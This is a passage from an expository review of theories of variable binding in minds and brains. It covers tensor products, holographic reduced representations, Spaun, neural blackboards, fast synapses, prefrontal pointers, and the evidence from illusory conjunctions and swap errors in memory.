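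Two numbers per role leave room for only two independent roles. If a sentence also had a recipient, no vector could have a dot product of 1 with the recipient role and 0 with both of the others. Exact reading needs at least as many role units as there are roles in use. With more roles than units, the code gets worse gradually. Smolensky calculates that when the role vectors are random lists of *N* numbers, the average crosstalk between two roles is about √(2/(π(*N* − 1))), or 0.08 when *N* is 100. The combined crosstalk becomes as strong as the right answer at about 13 bindings when *N* is 100 and about 26 when *N* is 400, so doubling the capacity takes four times as many role units. He considers this estimate very conservative, because it adds up errors that would partly cancel. McCoy and colleagues note that unbinding can remain highly accurate in practice when the roles aren't independent.

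### Two facts at once, and facts inside facts

Tensor products keep the parts of one sentence apart, but adding the codes for two sentences can still mix them up. In Smolensky's example, the roles are "first" and "second", and adding the code for *ab* to the code for *cd* gives the same total as adding the code for *ad* to the code for *cb*. Fodor and Pylyshyn's objection to conjunctive codes therefore applies here too. If "John loves Mary" and "Bill hates Sally" use the same agent and patient roles, the sum of their codes does not preserve who loves whom.

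One solution is to make the roles more specific. John could fill the role "one who loves Mary", which could itself be a product of the vectors for loving and for Mary. The code for the sentence then becomes loves ⊗ John ⊗ Mary, and adding the code for "Bill hates Sally" no longer causes confusion. Embedded sentences work similarly. In "Sam believes that John loves Mary", John is the lover within what is believed, so his part of the code is John ⊗ lover ⊗ believed.

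Binding by multiplication needs many units, because their number is the product of the vectors' dimensions. A filler of 100 numbers and a role of 100 numbers need 10,000 units. A second role vector of the same size brings this to a million, and a third to 100 million. Smolensky suggested a fixed limit on nesting depth. Some limit is realistic, since people struggle with deeply nested sentences, but a brain would run out of neurons after very few levels unless its vectors were short.

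Answering some questions about a structure also takes more than a weighted sum of the units. When the sentences are encoded as matrices, "cat chases cat" plus "dog chases dog" equals "cat chases dog" plus "dog chases cat". No weighted sum of the entries can therefore give 1 for each of the first two sentences and 0 for each of the others. A network needs a nonlinear step to detect whether the chaser and the chased are the same kind of animal. Smolensky proves the general result for memories meant to attach an arbitrary response to each structure.

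### Holographic reduced representations

Plate (1995), in *Holographic Reduced Representations*, found a way to stop the growth. He multiplies vectors by circular convolution, written ⊛ here, which produces a vector of the same length as the two that went in. The entry at position *j* of *r* ⊛ *f* is

Σ<sub>k</sub> *r*<sub>k</sub> *f*<sub>j−k</sub>

where positions wrap around, so the one before the first is the last. For example, take the role (1, 2, 0) and the filler (3, 0, 1). The first entry is 1 × 3 + 2 × 1 + 0 × 0 = 5, the second is 1 × 0 + 2 × 3 + 0 × 1 = 6, and the third is 1 × 1 + 2 × 0 + 0 × 3 = 1. The result is (5, 6, 1). A tensor product would keep all nine products of a role number and a filler number, while convolution adds them up in three groups of three. The code for a sentence is therefore as long as the code for a word, and it can fill a role in a larger sentence without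 any growth.

Compressing nine numbers into three loses information, so unbinding is only approximate. To read a role, the network convolves the stored vector with a copy of the role vector whose entries after the first are in reverse order. This works for long vectors whose entries are random, independent and zero on average. Even then, Plate's figures imply that reading a single binding returns about as much noise as signal. The method is still usable because the noise points in a random direction and so bears little resemblance to any other known item. A separate clean-up memory compares the result with every known item and returns the closest one.

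Plate also worked out how long the vectors need to be. To store *k* pairs from a vocabulary of *m* items, with a probability *q* of making any error when finding out which pairs are there, a good approximation is

*n* ≈ 4.5 (*k* + 0.7) ln(*m* / 30*q*<sup>4</sup>)

For a 1 per cent chance of error, this gives:

| Pairs stored | Items in the vocabulary | Numbers needed in the vector |
|---|---|---|
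| 3 | 1,000 | 365 |
| 5 | 1,000 | 562 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 1,056 |
| 3 | 1,000,000 | 480 |

A vocabulary a thousand times larger needs only about a third more numbers, which is encouraging for language. But the method wastes space. Plate calculates that three pairs from a vocabulary of 1,024 items contain about 60 bits of information, yet he would use 512 floating-point numbers to store them. The formula assumes that the items are unrelated and none appears in two pairs. "John loves Mary and Mary loves Sam" breaks the second assumption, which makes errors more likely.

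Plate tested the scheme on six short sentences with vectors of 512 numbers. The vectors for people shared some features, so Mark's vector was more similar to John's than to the one for fish. When Plate extracted the agent from the vector for "Mark ate the fish", the closest match was Mark at 0.62, followed by John at 0.47 and Paul at 0.41. The vectors for whole sentences also reflected word order. "John saw the fish" had a similarity of 0.71 with "John saw Mark" but only 0.33 with "The fish saw John", which has the same words in a different order.

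Nesting weakened the signal. When Plate read the eater from "Hunger caused Mark to eat the fish" in one step, the match scores were 0.27 for Mark, 0.23 for Paul and 0.22 for Luke. Mark was correctly the best match, but by a small margin. The match is stronger if the system first extracts the embedded sentence, cleans it up and then reads the eater from the clean copy, though this takes an extra step.

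The results also suggest which errors such a system would make. When Plate asked what role John had in "John saw Mark", seer scored 0.66 and the one seen scored 0.45, because Mark is also a person. For "John saw the fish", the one seen was not among the three best matches. If brains used this code, people should mix up roles more often when the participants are alike.

Another weakness of convolution is that *a* ⊛ *b* equals *b* ⊛ *a*. The drought is the cause inside an effect in "the flood caused the drought to cause a famine", but the effect inside a cause in "the flood's causing the drought caused a famine". Both sentences therefore bind the drought to the same product of the cause and effect roles. The flood and the famine make the complete codes differ, but a system that looks up only the drought's role can't tell the sentences apart. Plate solves this by shuffling the entries of the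 two vectors differently before convolving them, so that the order matters.

### Spaun

Chris Eliasmith's group at the University of Waterloo implemented Plate's method in simulated neurons. Their 2012 paper, *A Large-Scale Model of the Functioning Brain*, describes Spaun, a model with 2.5 million spiking neurons. Spaun takes images of digits and a few other symbols as input and draws its answers with a simulated arm.

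Neurons can compute a convolution using a shortcut that Plate also used, for speed. A Fourier transform rewrites a vector as a mixture of waves, and convolution then becomes multiplication, one pair of numbers at a time. Ordinary connections can compute the transform and its reverse because both are fixed weighted sums. Between these two steps, small groups of neurons each multiply two numbers. The wiring stays the same for every role and filler, including combinations new to the model, so convolution avoids the objection that fixed connections can't send information to new places.

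To remember the list 4, 3, 2, 6, Spaun holds the sum

first ⊛ four + second ⊛ three + third ⊛ two + fourth ⊛ six

in neurons whose activity sustains itself. It recalls the beginning and end of a list better than the middle, as people do. It can also answer questions about the list, such as which digit came third or where the 6 was. In another task, the model saw examples in which a string such as 0 0 7 4 turned into 7 4, and it then applied the same change to a new string. That requires something like a variable, because the rule has to carry over digits that were not in the examples. Spaun had eight tasks in all. The others were recognising digits, copying the style of a handwritten digit, learning from reward which of three options was best, counting, and completing patterns like those in intelligence tests. It switched between them without any change to the model.

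Spaun is strong evidence that spiking neurons could bind by convolution, but much weaker evidence that real neurons do. Its designers calculated most of the connection strengths in advance, and the model learned what to do only in the task with rewards. It also used very few symbols, which makes clean-up easy. Eric Crawford, Matthew Gingerich and Eliasmith addressed this last limitation in 2016 by using the same kind of code to store the relations between more than 100,000 concepts from WordNet, a database of English words.

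### Does the cat have to be there?

The written sentence "the cat chases the dog" contains the word "cat", but in a tensor product of two long vectors, no group of units holds the cat vector. Each unit usually mixes contributions from the cat and the dog. In *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity* (1991, first published 1990), Fodor and McLaughlin argue that Smolensky's answer therefore fails.

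They define a classical constituent as one that is present whenever the whole is present. The cat vector fails this test. They grant that tensor products have constituents in some extended sense, but argue that such a code only represents a structure and does not have one. Their main worry is that only the activity of the binding units is physically present, so only that activity can cause anything. They thought it would be a miracle if the network nevertheless behaved as though the cat and the dog were separate parts.

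Smolensky replied several times, most fully in a 1995 paper. His main point is that one state has two correct descriptions. In a paper on grammar, he explains that a mental representation is a pattern of activity when analysed at the lower level and a symbolic structure when analysed at the higher one. He accepts that the units and connections cause everything the network does. The roles and fillers explain what the network is doing and why it gets the right answers.

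The mathematics makes this view more convincing. Smolensky's 1990 paper proves that basic operations on structures, such as removing the first item of a list or taking one branch of a tree, correspond to fixed linear operations on the codes. In the cat and dog example, multiplying [1 0; 0 1] by [0 1; 1 0] swaps its columns and gives [0 1; 1 0], which turns "cat chases dog" into "dog chases cat". The same multiplication reverses the roles of any two animals, and the network never has to extract the cat. Zhang and McCoy show that replacing filler *f* with *f*′ in role *r* always changes the code by (*f*′ − *f*) ⊗ *r*, whatever fills the other roles. A process that responds to this change is therefore responding to the filler.

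David Chalmers tested the point with a different compressed code in 1990. He trained a network to convert the codes of active sentences directly into the codes of their passive versions, and it also worked on sentences it had not been trained on.

In *Language of Thought*, Aydede observes that Fodor and McLaughlin never really argue that a part must be explicitly present to have effects, beyond asking how else it could have them. He regards this as an empirical question, but he doesn't side with Smolensky either. He argues that if a network's codes have parts and its processes are sensitive to them, it has a language of thought, the symbolic system that Fodor defended, whether or not the parts sit side by side. Guarini disagrees in *Tensor Products and Split-Level Architecture*, using Smolensky's two levels to argue that networks can explain systematicity without a classical architecture.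 McLaughlin continued the exchange in *Classical constituents in Smolensky's ICS architecture* (1997), a partial reply to Smolensky.

Aydede's verdict is good enough for anyone who only wants to know whether a system keeps track of who did what, but a more serious objection remains. Fodor and McLaughlin wanted a theory on which minds have to be systematic as a matter of natural law. A network that multiplies vectors for John and Mary by vectors for lover and beloved can represent "Mary loves John" as easily as "John loves Mary", but nothing about networks in general forces them to use such a code. Hadley calls the appeal to natural law untenable and doubts that any existing connectionist system would do better than Smolensky's if Fodor and McLaughlin were right. Researchers can also test part of the objection by checking whether networks learn this code in training without anyone building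 it in. McCoy and colleagues have found close approximations to tensor products inside trained networks.

### Evidence from brains

Neurons can apparently multiply. In the 1980s, Richard Andersen and colleagues found cells in the parietal cortex of monkeys whose response to a spot of light was roughly the product of two signals, one for where the light fell on the retina and one for where the eyes pointed. A tensor product needs units of this kind, although these cells combine two spatial signals rather than a role with a filler.

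The closest match so far comes from memory for sequences. Yang Xie and colleagues (2022) trained monkeys to remember two or three locations on a screen in order, and recorded from thousands of prefrontal neurons during the memory delay. The activity was approximately a sum of separate parts, one each for the first, second and third locations. The parts used different directions in the space of possible activity, but many of the same neurons contributed to all of them. A decomposition fitted to some sequences also worked for new ones.

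A sum of tensor products would look like this. If the brain stores *W*(*f* ⊗ *r*) for some fixed linear map *W*, the result for each role is some matrix *A*<sub>r</sub> times the filler, and the total is

*A*<sub>first</sub> *f*<sub>1</sub> + *A*<sub>second</sub> *f*<sub>2</sub> + *A*<sub>third</sub> *f*<sub>3</sub>

But a brain with a separate store for each position would also fit the formula. The overlap between the neurons counts against completely separate stores, but it does not show that the brain multiplies items by roles. One could test for multiplication by looking for a consistent relation between the three matrices, for example by predicting the third from what is known about the role vectors.

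There is less evidence about sentences. Steven Frankland and Joshua Greene (2015) scanned people as they read sentences such as "the truck hit the ball" and "the ball hit the truck". In the left temporal lobe, one area carried information about what did the hitting and a neighbouring area carried information about what was hit, which suggests that the brain stores each role separately. Matthias Lalisse and Smolensky reanalysed the data in 2021 using a model that represents a sentence as a sum of role-specific patterns. They concluded that the patterns for the two roles overlap, as in the example with (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8). But brain scans average over huge numbers of neurons, so the patterns could overlap in a scan without overlapping in the cells.

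None of these studies found a sign of circular convolution in particular. In *Tensors and compositionality in neural systems*, Martin and Doumas (2019) argue that a brain that multiplied fillers by roles could not achieve the compositionality of human thought and language. Doumas helped develop DORA, and their concern is similar to Holyoak and Hummel's, since multiplication gives the same role or filler a different pattern in each binding. Overlapping roles and exact unbinding partly address this, since they let a network recognise the cat in both roles and recover its original vector. How well that would work in the brain depends on how noisy its neurons are and how similar its role vectors are, and recordings have not yet established either.

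## The view that binding needs dedicated connections or pointers

A brain might also record who did what in its connections, with a place for each role and a physical link from that place to whatever fills it. The simplest version is the conjunctive code, which has a separate unit for each combination. Ten colours and ten shapes need 100 units. Ten thousand nouns in three sentence roles (say giver, recipient and thing given) need only 30,000, if each unit stands for one noun in one role. But when two sentences are represented at once, those units don't record which nouns belong to which sentence, as Fodor and Pylyshyn showed with John, Mary, Bill and Sally. A unit for each combination of giver, recipient and thing given could record this, but a single verb would then need a trillion units (10,000 × 10,000 × 10,000), more than ten times the roughly 86 billion neurons in the human brain.

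### Units that respond to several combinations

The count assumes that each unit responds to exactly one combination. In *Neural Mechanisms of Binding in the Hippocampus and Neocortex*, Cer and O'Reilly instead propose a coarse conjunctive code, in which each unit responds to several combinations and only the units' combined activity identifies the scene.

In their example, a network has one unit for each of three colours and one for each of three shapes. A seventh unit responds to a red circle, a green square or a blue triangle. It turns on for a blue square beside a red circle but stays off for a red square beside a blue circle. Together, the seven units identify the pairing for any two objects that differ in both colour and shape. The seventh unit can't do this alone, because it responds the same way to a red circle and a green square, so the other six are needed to show which colours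 and shapes are present.

The trick gets harder as the number of features grows. If we add yellow and star to the features and let the seventh unit respond to yellow stars as well, it stays off both for a red triangle beside a green star and for a red star beside a green triangle. The network needs more units of this kind to distinguish the two scenes.

Cer and O'Reilly calculate the smallest number of on/off units that could work. If there are *N* objects, each with *D* kinds of feature, and each feature has *F* possible values, the number of possible scenes is *F*<sup>DN</sup>. Giving each scene its own pattern takes at least

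log<sub>2</sub>(*F*<sup>DN</sup>) = *N* × *D* × log<sub>2</sub> *F*

units. For four objects with 32 kinds of feature and 16 values for each, this comes to 4 × 32 × 4 = 512. A unit for every possible object would require more than 10<sup>38</sup>. By the same reasoning, 40 units are enough to give each of the trillion sets of three nouns its own pattern.

This is a lower bound, and Cer and O'Reilly acknowledge that it doesn't show whether real connections could produce such patterns. A code that compact might also represent "the dog chased the cat" and "the dog chased the rat" with patterns that have nothing in common, so what the network learned about one sentence would not help with the other.

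They therefore also trained a network to test how well it would generalise. The network received three items and an instruction to put them in a certain order. After training on 432 examples, a third of all possible ones, it made only two errors on 138 new ones. This is good evidence that a coarse code can handle new combinations, but weaker evidence that it can handle new role-filler pairs, because with so many examples each item had probably appeared in every position during training.

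A coarse code also takes a lot of training to develop, so it can't explain how someone remembers a surprising sentence after hearing it once. Cer and O'Reilly propose that the hippocampus quickly stores new combinations and the prefrontal cortex keeps active the ones needed for the current task.

### The blackboard

Van der Velde and de Kamps avoid storing combinations by connecting words through a shared workspace, which they call a neural blackboard. Each word has an assembly, a group of neurons that acts as a unit. The blackboard contains a limited number of other assemblies for nouns, verbs and sentences. Every noun has a connection to every noun assembly, but each connection has a gate that is normally closed. "Tom owns a book" works as follows:

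1. The word "Tom" activates its assembly, and a gate opens between that assembly and a free noun assembly, N1.
2. In the same way, "owns" gets a link to a verb assembly, V1, and "book" gets a link to a second noun assembly, N2.
3. Gates open inside the blackboard to link N1 to the sentence as its subject and N2 to V1 as the thing owned.
4. For each open gate, a group of neurons stays active and keeps it open. When this activity dies away the gate closes, and the same assemblies can serve another sentence.

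The question "What does Tom own?" activates the assemblies for "Tom" and "own", and through them N1 and V1. It also triggers a signal that opens the gates between verbs and their objects. Activity then flows from V1 to N2 and on to the answer, "book".

This design needs far fewer neurons. With 20 noun assemblies in the blackboard, 10,000 nouns would need 200,000 gated connections, and the same connections would serve every sentence. Van der Velde and de Kamps compare this to air travel, where passengers can fly between any two small airports through a few hubs, though few pairs have a direct flight. The design also handles Jackendoff's sentence about two stars, because the assembly for "star" can link to N1 and N2 at once, with "little" attached to one and "big" to the other.

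A new name such as Sonnet has no assembly yet, so Van der Velde and de Kamps add a second blackboard for speech sounds. There, the parts of the name, /so/, /nn/ and /et/, link to a free word assembly, which then links to the sentence like any other noun. This works because a language has a limited number of sounds. The design predicts that people will struggle to take in new words from a language whose sounds they never learned.

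There is little direct evidence for the blackboard. Van der Velde and de Kamps cite a 2011 imaging study by Christophe Pallier and colleagues, in which some brain areas responded to the structure of sentences even when made-up words replaced the real ones. This result fits a blackboard separate from the words, but it would also fit any other theory that separates structure from content.

### Does every theory need such wiring?

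Feldman argued that models with fixed connections cannot bind new combinations, because the connections for a new combination would not exist yet. Van der Velde and de Kamps argue instead that only models with a suitable connection structure can bind at all. A binding helps an animal only if it affects what the animal does. When someone is asked who is brilliant and answers "Sonnet", a sound leads to a movement of the mouth, which requires a path through the brain from the sound to the movement. The binding has to influence which path the activity takes.

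They illustrate the point with an office building at night. A person in the street can see lights on in three rooms and may conclude that the people inside are working together. Someone in one of those rooms can't see the other lights. Like the person in the street, a researcher can observe two neurons firing in step, but the recording doesn't show that anything in the brain detects the match. The two signals may even reach a third neuron at different times if one has further to travel.

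SHRUTI does contain such a detector, a node for the whole fact that John gave Mary a book. The node becomes active when each role fires in step with the right filler. Van der Velde and de Kamps object that a new fact about Sonnet would need a new node with its own connections. Their objection seems right for recognising a stored fact, but less convincing for how SHRUTI passes bindings along a rule, because the connection from "recipient" to "owner" carries the time slot of whoever is the recipient.

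Their argument shows that synchrony can't replace wiring, but it doesn't show that the wiring stores the binding. Spaun also depends on fixed connections to multiply vectors and read the results, yet it stores a binding such as "third place holds a two" in the activity of its neurons.

### Synapses that change in a tenth of a second

The gates of a blackboard stay open only while certain neurons keep firing. *Variable binding by synaptic strength change* (Huyck, 2009) instead stored bindings in the synapses, so that they could outlast the firing. The simulations used a rule, dating back to the psychologist Donald Hebb, that strengthens a connection when the neurons on both sides fire together. Each network first learned ten letters and ten numbers, then had to link a letter to a number, recall the pair, and forget it.

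Huyck first tried lasting changes, which random background firing would gradually erase. Recall succeeded in 192 of 200 tests, but only with finely tuned settings. Lowering the target for the total strength of a neuron's connections from 21 to 20 cut the success rate to 45 per cent. A deeper difficulty is that a process that erases the link between a letter and a number can also erase the network's memory of the letter.

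Synapses that weaken by themselves worked much better. Each one gained 0.1 in strength, up to a maximum of 1, whenever the neurons on both sides fired together, and lost 0.004 for every step the sending neuron was silent. A step represents about 10 milliseconds, so a binding takes a tenth of a second to form and disappears after two and a half seconds without use. The networks formed and erased all 100 test bindings correctly. In another test, they held four bindings at once, and all 400 recalls were correct, with no crosstalk.

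When two letters shared a number, each letter still retrieved the right number every time. The number should have retrieved both letters, but in 21 of 200 tests one letter hardly responded, because the letters inhibited each other.

This mechanism can't form two bindings at the same moment. If a red square and a blue circle appear together, the neurons for all four features fire, and the rule strengthens the link from red to circle as much as the link from red to square. Huyck suggests that attention could process one object at a time, or that another mechanism, such as the blackboard, could separate the objects first.

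Fast changes in synapses are well established in brains, particularly in the hippocampus. Van der Velde and de Kamps describe a 2014 experiment in which Jane Wang and colleagues used magnetic pulses to strengthen the connection between the hippocampus and part of the parietal cortex. People then got better at remembering arbitrary pairs of faces and words, and the effect lasted up to a day. But a link between a face and a word is only an association and doesn't represent which of the two acted on the other, so representing a sentence would need further links to roles.

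### Pointers in the prefrontal cortex

Another option is to give each role its own store, with one set of neurons for the agent and another for the patient, but Hayworth pointed out that learning in one set doesn't carry over to the other. In *Indirection and symbol-like processing in the prefrontal cortex and basal ganglia*, Kriete, Noelle and colleagues (2013) use pointers to avoid this problem. In computing, a pointer is a stored address that a program uses to find something. A role would then hold the address of its filler instead of a copy of it.

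Their model relies on two facts about anatomy. The prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, contains small patches of neurons called stripes, with dense connections inside each stripe and few between them. The basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain, form loops with these stripes. In the model, the basal ganglia act as gates that control when a stripe takes in new information, holds it or sends it out.

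When the model receives "Bob ate steak", it stores each word in a filler stripe. If "steak" goes into stripe 3, the stripe for the patient role stores the address of stripe 3. When the model later has to name the patient, the basal ganglia open the patient's stripe, the address stored there opens stripe 3, and the model outputs "steak".

Kriete and colleagues tested this with ten words and three roles, which give 1,000 possible sentences. They trained four networks on 200 of these until each network got at least 95 per cent right, then tried three kinds of new sentence. The first kind recombined words that had each appeared in every role. The second combined words that had never shared a sentence in training. The third and hardest kind used a word as the patient that had never been the patient in training.

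| Network | New combinations | Words never seen together | Words new to the role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple recurrent network, with no separate stores | poor | poor | poor |
| Separate stores, all read at once | good | poor | poor |
| Separate stores, read one at a time | good | good | poor |
| Pointers | good | good | good |

The networks with separate stores failed the hardest test because the store for the patient role had never learned to represent the new word. The pointer network only needed to have used the address before, since any word could be stored there.

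This is the kind of generalisation that systematicity requires, although the vocabulary had only ten words. Kriete and colleagues told the network each word's role, which a listener would have to work out from the grammar. They laid out the map of addresses by hand, and the pointers can't nest to arbitrary depth. Kriete and colleagues see some of these limits as an advantage, because human systematicity has limits too. They also object that the brain shows little sign of special circuits for multiplying vectors. The loops between the prefrontal cortex and the basal ganglia are real, but nobody has shown that they carry addresses.

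### Agent and patient in the left temporal lobe

The best-known evidence for separate stores comes from the second experiment in Frankland and Greene's 2015 imaging study, which found neighbouring patches of the left temporal lobe, one for the agent and one for the patient.

*Distributed neural encoding of binding to thematic roles* (Lalisse and Smolensky, 2021) describes the design of Frankland and Greene's experiment. Twenty-five people read sentences made from four nouns (man, girl, dog and cat) and five verbs, such as "chased" and "bumped". No noun appeared twice in a sentence, which left 60 different events, and each person read about each event six times. Half of the sentences were passive, so the agent did not always come first. Frankland and Greene trained a classifier on sentences with four of the verbs and used it to identify the agent or the patient in sentences with the fifth.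 The classifier could succeed only if the neural pattern for "dog as agent" was similar across verbs.

The classifier was at most about one percentage point more accurate than guessing, which would be right 25 per cent of the time. Effects this small are common in brain scanning, where the signal is very noisy. In each patch, the classifier could identify only one of the two roles. Frankland and Greene compared the patches to data registers in a computer.

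The comparison depends on each patch carrying only one role, and a failure to detect the patient doesn't show that it is absent. Lalisse and Smolensky reasoned that if the agent patch has no information about patients, a model of its activity should not improve when it includes the patient. Their models did improve. In the agent patch, accuracy rose from 25.6 to 26.1 per cent for agents and from 25.6 to 26.3 per cent for patients. In the patient patch, accuracy for patients rose from 26.5 to 27.3 per cent. They concluded from this that the two roles overlap. Their analysis was exploratory, and they did not correct for the number of comparisons, so it casts doubt on separate registers without ruling them out.

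The 2015 paper also included a replication of the second experiment with different people and sentences. Frankland and Greene (2020) later published the full data from that group in *Two Ways to Build a Thought*, analysing scans of 48 people who had each read 240 sentences. The left temporal area again represented broad roles, such as the woman as agent, that stayed the same across verbs. The roles followed meaning rather than grammar. In "the hawk noticed the moose", the hawk is the grammatical subject but also the one affected, and the area's activity grouped it with the moose in "the hawk frightened the moose".

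A region at the front of the brain instead carried narrow combinations, such as the woman as chaser. This is a conjunctive code, and the brain may have enough neurons for one, since ten thousand nouns, a thousand verbs and two roles make 20 million combinations. But the same units would be active for "John loves Mary and Bill loves Sally" and "John loves Sally and Bill loves Mary".

The replication comes from the same laboratory, and scans alone can't show that the brain uses what a classifier finds. Frankland and Greene cite other research that helps with the second problem by showing that damage to this part of the temporal lobe makes people worse at tasks that depend on who did what to whom.

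The scans don't show whether the area holds copies of the nouns or pointers to them. *A Model for Structured Information Representation in Neural Networks of the Brain* simulates the experiments using links between roles and words stored elsewhere, so pointers could also explain the results. The results do count against the brain assigning new addresses for each sentence, because a classifier can recognise "dog as agent" only if the brain activity for it is roughly the same each time.

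### Wiring, timing or pattern

LISA links the dog to the chaser role through the timing of their neurons' firing. In a tensor product or Plate's code, the link is in the pattern of activity, which the brain could copy to another set of neurons without losing the link. In a blackboard, the link is an open route between two places, and it means nothing outside the network that contains them. Pointers, both in the prefrontal model and in the versions researchers have found in transformers, fall between a pattern and a route, because an address is a pattern of activity that works only if the wiring leads from it to the right place.

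Huyck's simulated synapses are the clearest case of a link stored in wiring, and experiments could test whether people store bindings this way. In the simulations, bindings survived about a second and a half in which none of the neurons involved fired. If the same happened in a person who still knew who had chased whom, neither the timing of firing nor a pattern of activity could have stored the answer.

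## Which theory fits the errors people make

Researchers have not been able to determine from brain recordings whether people bind by timing, by multiplying vectors or through dedicated connections. Errors are another kind of evidence, because two mechanisms that usually give the same right answer may fail in different ways. Misbinding, in which someone has the right items but pairs them wrongly, occurs in vision, short-term memory and sentence comprehension.

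### Colours on the wrong letters

In *A Feature-Integration Theory of Attention*, Treisman and Gelade (1980) proposed that people register colours and shapes separately across a whole scene and must attend to each object in turn to join its features. Search times fit this idea. In *Visual Coding of Features and Objects*, Treisman reports that people find a green item equally fast however many items of other colours surround it. Finding a green T among other green letters and Ts of other colours takes about 60 milliseconds longer for each extra item.

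If the theory is right, people who have no time to attend to each object should sometimes see a colour on the wrong shape. Treisman and Hilary Schmidt tested this in 1982. They flashed a row of three coloured letters with a digit at each end, for about a fifth of a second by Treisman's later account. Observers had to name both digits first, which kept their attention spread across the row, and then report any coloured letters they had seen. In about a third of trials they put a colour on the wrong letter, nearly as often as they reported a correct combination. They less often reported colours and letters that were not in the display. Treisman and Schmidt called the wrong pairings illusory conjunctions.

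Some of these errors must be guesses that happened to match the other letter's colour. Henderson and McClelland (2020), in *Intrusions into the shadow of attention*, explain the usual correction for a display of two letters in two of four possible colours. Someone who missed a letter's colour and guesses will name the right colour a quarter of the time, the other letter's colour a quarter of the time, and one of the two absent colours half the time. Suppose that in 100 trials a person names the other letter's colour 12 times and an absent colour 10 times. Guesses land on the other letter's colour half as often as on an absent colour, so about 5 of the 12 were guesses and about 7 were illusory conjunctions.

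The correction assumes that people guess at random, but they are more likely to mistake a badly seen green letter for a blue one than for a red one. Ivry and Prinzmetal (1991), in *Effect of feature similarity on illusory conjunctions*, point out that someone who reports a blue X may have taken the blue from a neighbouring O or misjudged the colour of a green X. Donk (1999), in *Illusory conjunctions are an illusion*, extended this kind of doubt to illusory conjunctions in general, and Prinzmetal, Diedrichsen and Ivry defended the phenomenon two years later.

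Researchers also disagree about the role of attention. Treisman and Schmidt found no illusory conjunctions when observers did not have to report digits, but *Illusory conjunctions* objects that the two conditions also differed in exposure time, in how soon people gave their report and in whether they knew where to look. Henderson and McClelland examined the delay and found that the errors disappeared when people reported the letter before the digits. When people learned only after the display which to report first, reporting the letter first reduced the errors but did not eliminate them. So forgetting explains some of the errors, but probably not all. Letters very close together are a different case, because they interfere with each other even when people look at them for a long time without distraction.

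People bind some features correctly even at a glance. Hann (1994), in *Perceived Quality and Number of Illusorily Combined Visual Features*, calculates how often people would make errors if they joined colours and letters at random. Three colours can go with three letters in six ways, and only one is right, so 83 per cent of reports would contain a wrong pairing. If people attended to one letter and paired the other two at random, the figure would be 50 per cent. Treisman and Schmidt's first experiment found 39 per cent. In Hann's own experiments, people who saw an illusory plus sign, made from separate horizontal and vertical lines, were also less confident than people who saw a real one.

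### A man who saw colours float away

Brain damage can cause similar errors without any time pressure. In 1995, Friedman-Hill, Robertson and Treisman described R.M., a patient who had two strokes that damaged both parietal lobes. UC Davis' *Patient Reveals Clues to How Brain 'Binds' Images Together* reports that R.M. looked at a red X and a yellow O and said that he saw a yellow X. He also complained that "the color is floating off to one side". *The Role of Neural Mechanisms of Attention in Solving the Binding Problem* (Reynolds and Desimone, 1999) reports that he often made such errors even after looking for ten seconds, but did much better at detecting an item that stood out from the rest.

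The damaged region processes where things are, so R.M.'s case is good evidence that people use location to work out which colour belongs to which shape. His case helps less in choosing between the three views, because each requires some process to match colours to shapes before the brain can store the result. Huyck's simulated synapses and Roelfsema's firing-rate theory do explain illusory conjunctions most directly, because both bind one object at a time. A synchrony theory must also explain why timing fails when attention is spread out.

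### A prediction that only synchrony makes

Goldfarb and Treisman, in *Counting Multidimensional Objects*, found a case that binding by synchrony should have difficulty with. Suppose the neurons for red fire in step with those for every place that contains something red, and the neurons for X do the same with every place that contains an X. This works if all the Xs are red, or if none are. But if a display contains a red X, a green X and a red O, the neurons for the red X's place have to fire in step with both groups, so the neurons for the green X and the red O would also fire in step with each other. To avoid this, the brain would have to process colour and shape one after the other.

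People were indeed slower to compare the number of Xs with the number of red letters in mixed displays. Goldfarb and Sabah (2015), in *Multidimensional representation of objects*, found the same in a dozen students comparing the number of As with the number of red letters. The students took 3.8 seconds on average for mixed displays and 3.4 seconds when none of the As was red.

This is a modest success for synchrony. The prediction assumes that a feature gets only one time slot per cycle, but in LISA the unit for "human" fires in two. Consistent displays may also allow a shortcut under any theory. If every A is red, one more red letter is enough to show that there are more reds than As. Goldfarb and Sabah also found that a red capital A and a red small a counted as consistent when the task treated them as the same letter. The delay therefore depends on how people group the letters for the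 task, not just on early visual processing.

### Swap errors in memory

In memory experiments, people have more time to look at the display and are tested after it has gone. *A Probabilistic Palimpsest Model of Visual Short-term Memory* describes a typical task. Several coloured bars at different tilts appear for a second, and the screen goes blank for a second. One bar then reappears in its original colour but at a random tilt, and the person turns it to the tilt they remember.

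An answer close to the right tilt suggests an imprecise memory, while an answer close to the tilt of a different bar suggests a swap error. Guesses should fall anywhere. Bays, Catalao and Husain turned this into a formula in 2009. If the right answer is *t* and the *m* other items have the values *o*<sub>1</sub> to *o*<sub>m</sub>, the probability of the answer *x* on a circular scale is

*p*(*x*) = α φ(*x* − *t*) + (β/*m*) Σ<sub>i</sub> φ(*x* − *o*<sub>i</sub>) + γ/2π

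Here φ is a bell-shaped curve that represents the imprecision of memory, and α, β and γ are the shares of correct retrievals, swaps and guesses, which add up to one. The researcher finds the values that best fit a person's answers. Swaps became much more common as the number of items increased. *Forgetting What Was Where* found the same when people had to remember where objects had been, and it also found more swaps after longer delays.

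The estimated shares of guesses and swaps depend on the shape chosen for φ, since a wide miss looks like a guess or a swap if the curve has thin tails. In *Evaluating and excluding swap errors in analogue tests of working memory*, Bays (2016) used a method with fewer assumptions and estimated that swaps make up more than a third of answers with eight items. But Williams, Robinson and Brady (2022) argue in *There Is no Theory-Free Measure of "Swaps" in Visual Working Memory Experiments* that every estimate depends on some model of memory. The finding that swaps become more common as the number of items grows seems more reliable than any particular estimate of their rate.

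The similarity of the items is better evidence of the cause. Bays found that when the cue is a location, people are most likely to report the items nearest to it. McMaster, Tomić and colleagues (2022), in *Swap errors in visual working memory are fully explained by cue-feature variability*, traced this to imprecise memory for the cue. Suppose someone remembers a red bar tilted at 40 degrees and a green one at 50, and has to name the colour of the bar at 40. If the remembered tilts have drifted to 47 and 42, green is the better match, although the person remembers both colours perfectly. When McMaster and colleagues made the cue feature harder to remember, swaps increased by an amount they could predict from the size of people's errors in reporting that feature. A person who had forgotten the item and was guessing strategically would not produce this pattern.

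This account also explains part of the effect of the number of items. Two items spread evenly around a circle are 180 degrees apart, but with eight, neighboring items are only 45 degrees apart, so each item usually has a close competitor.

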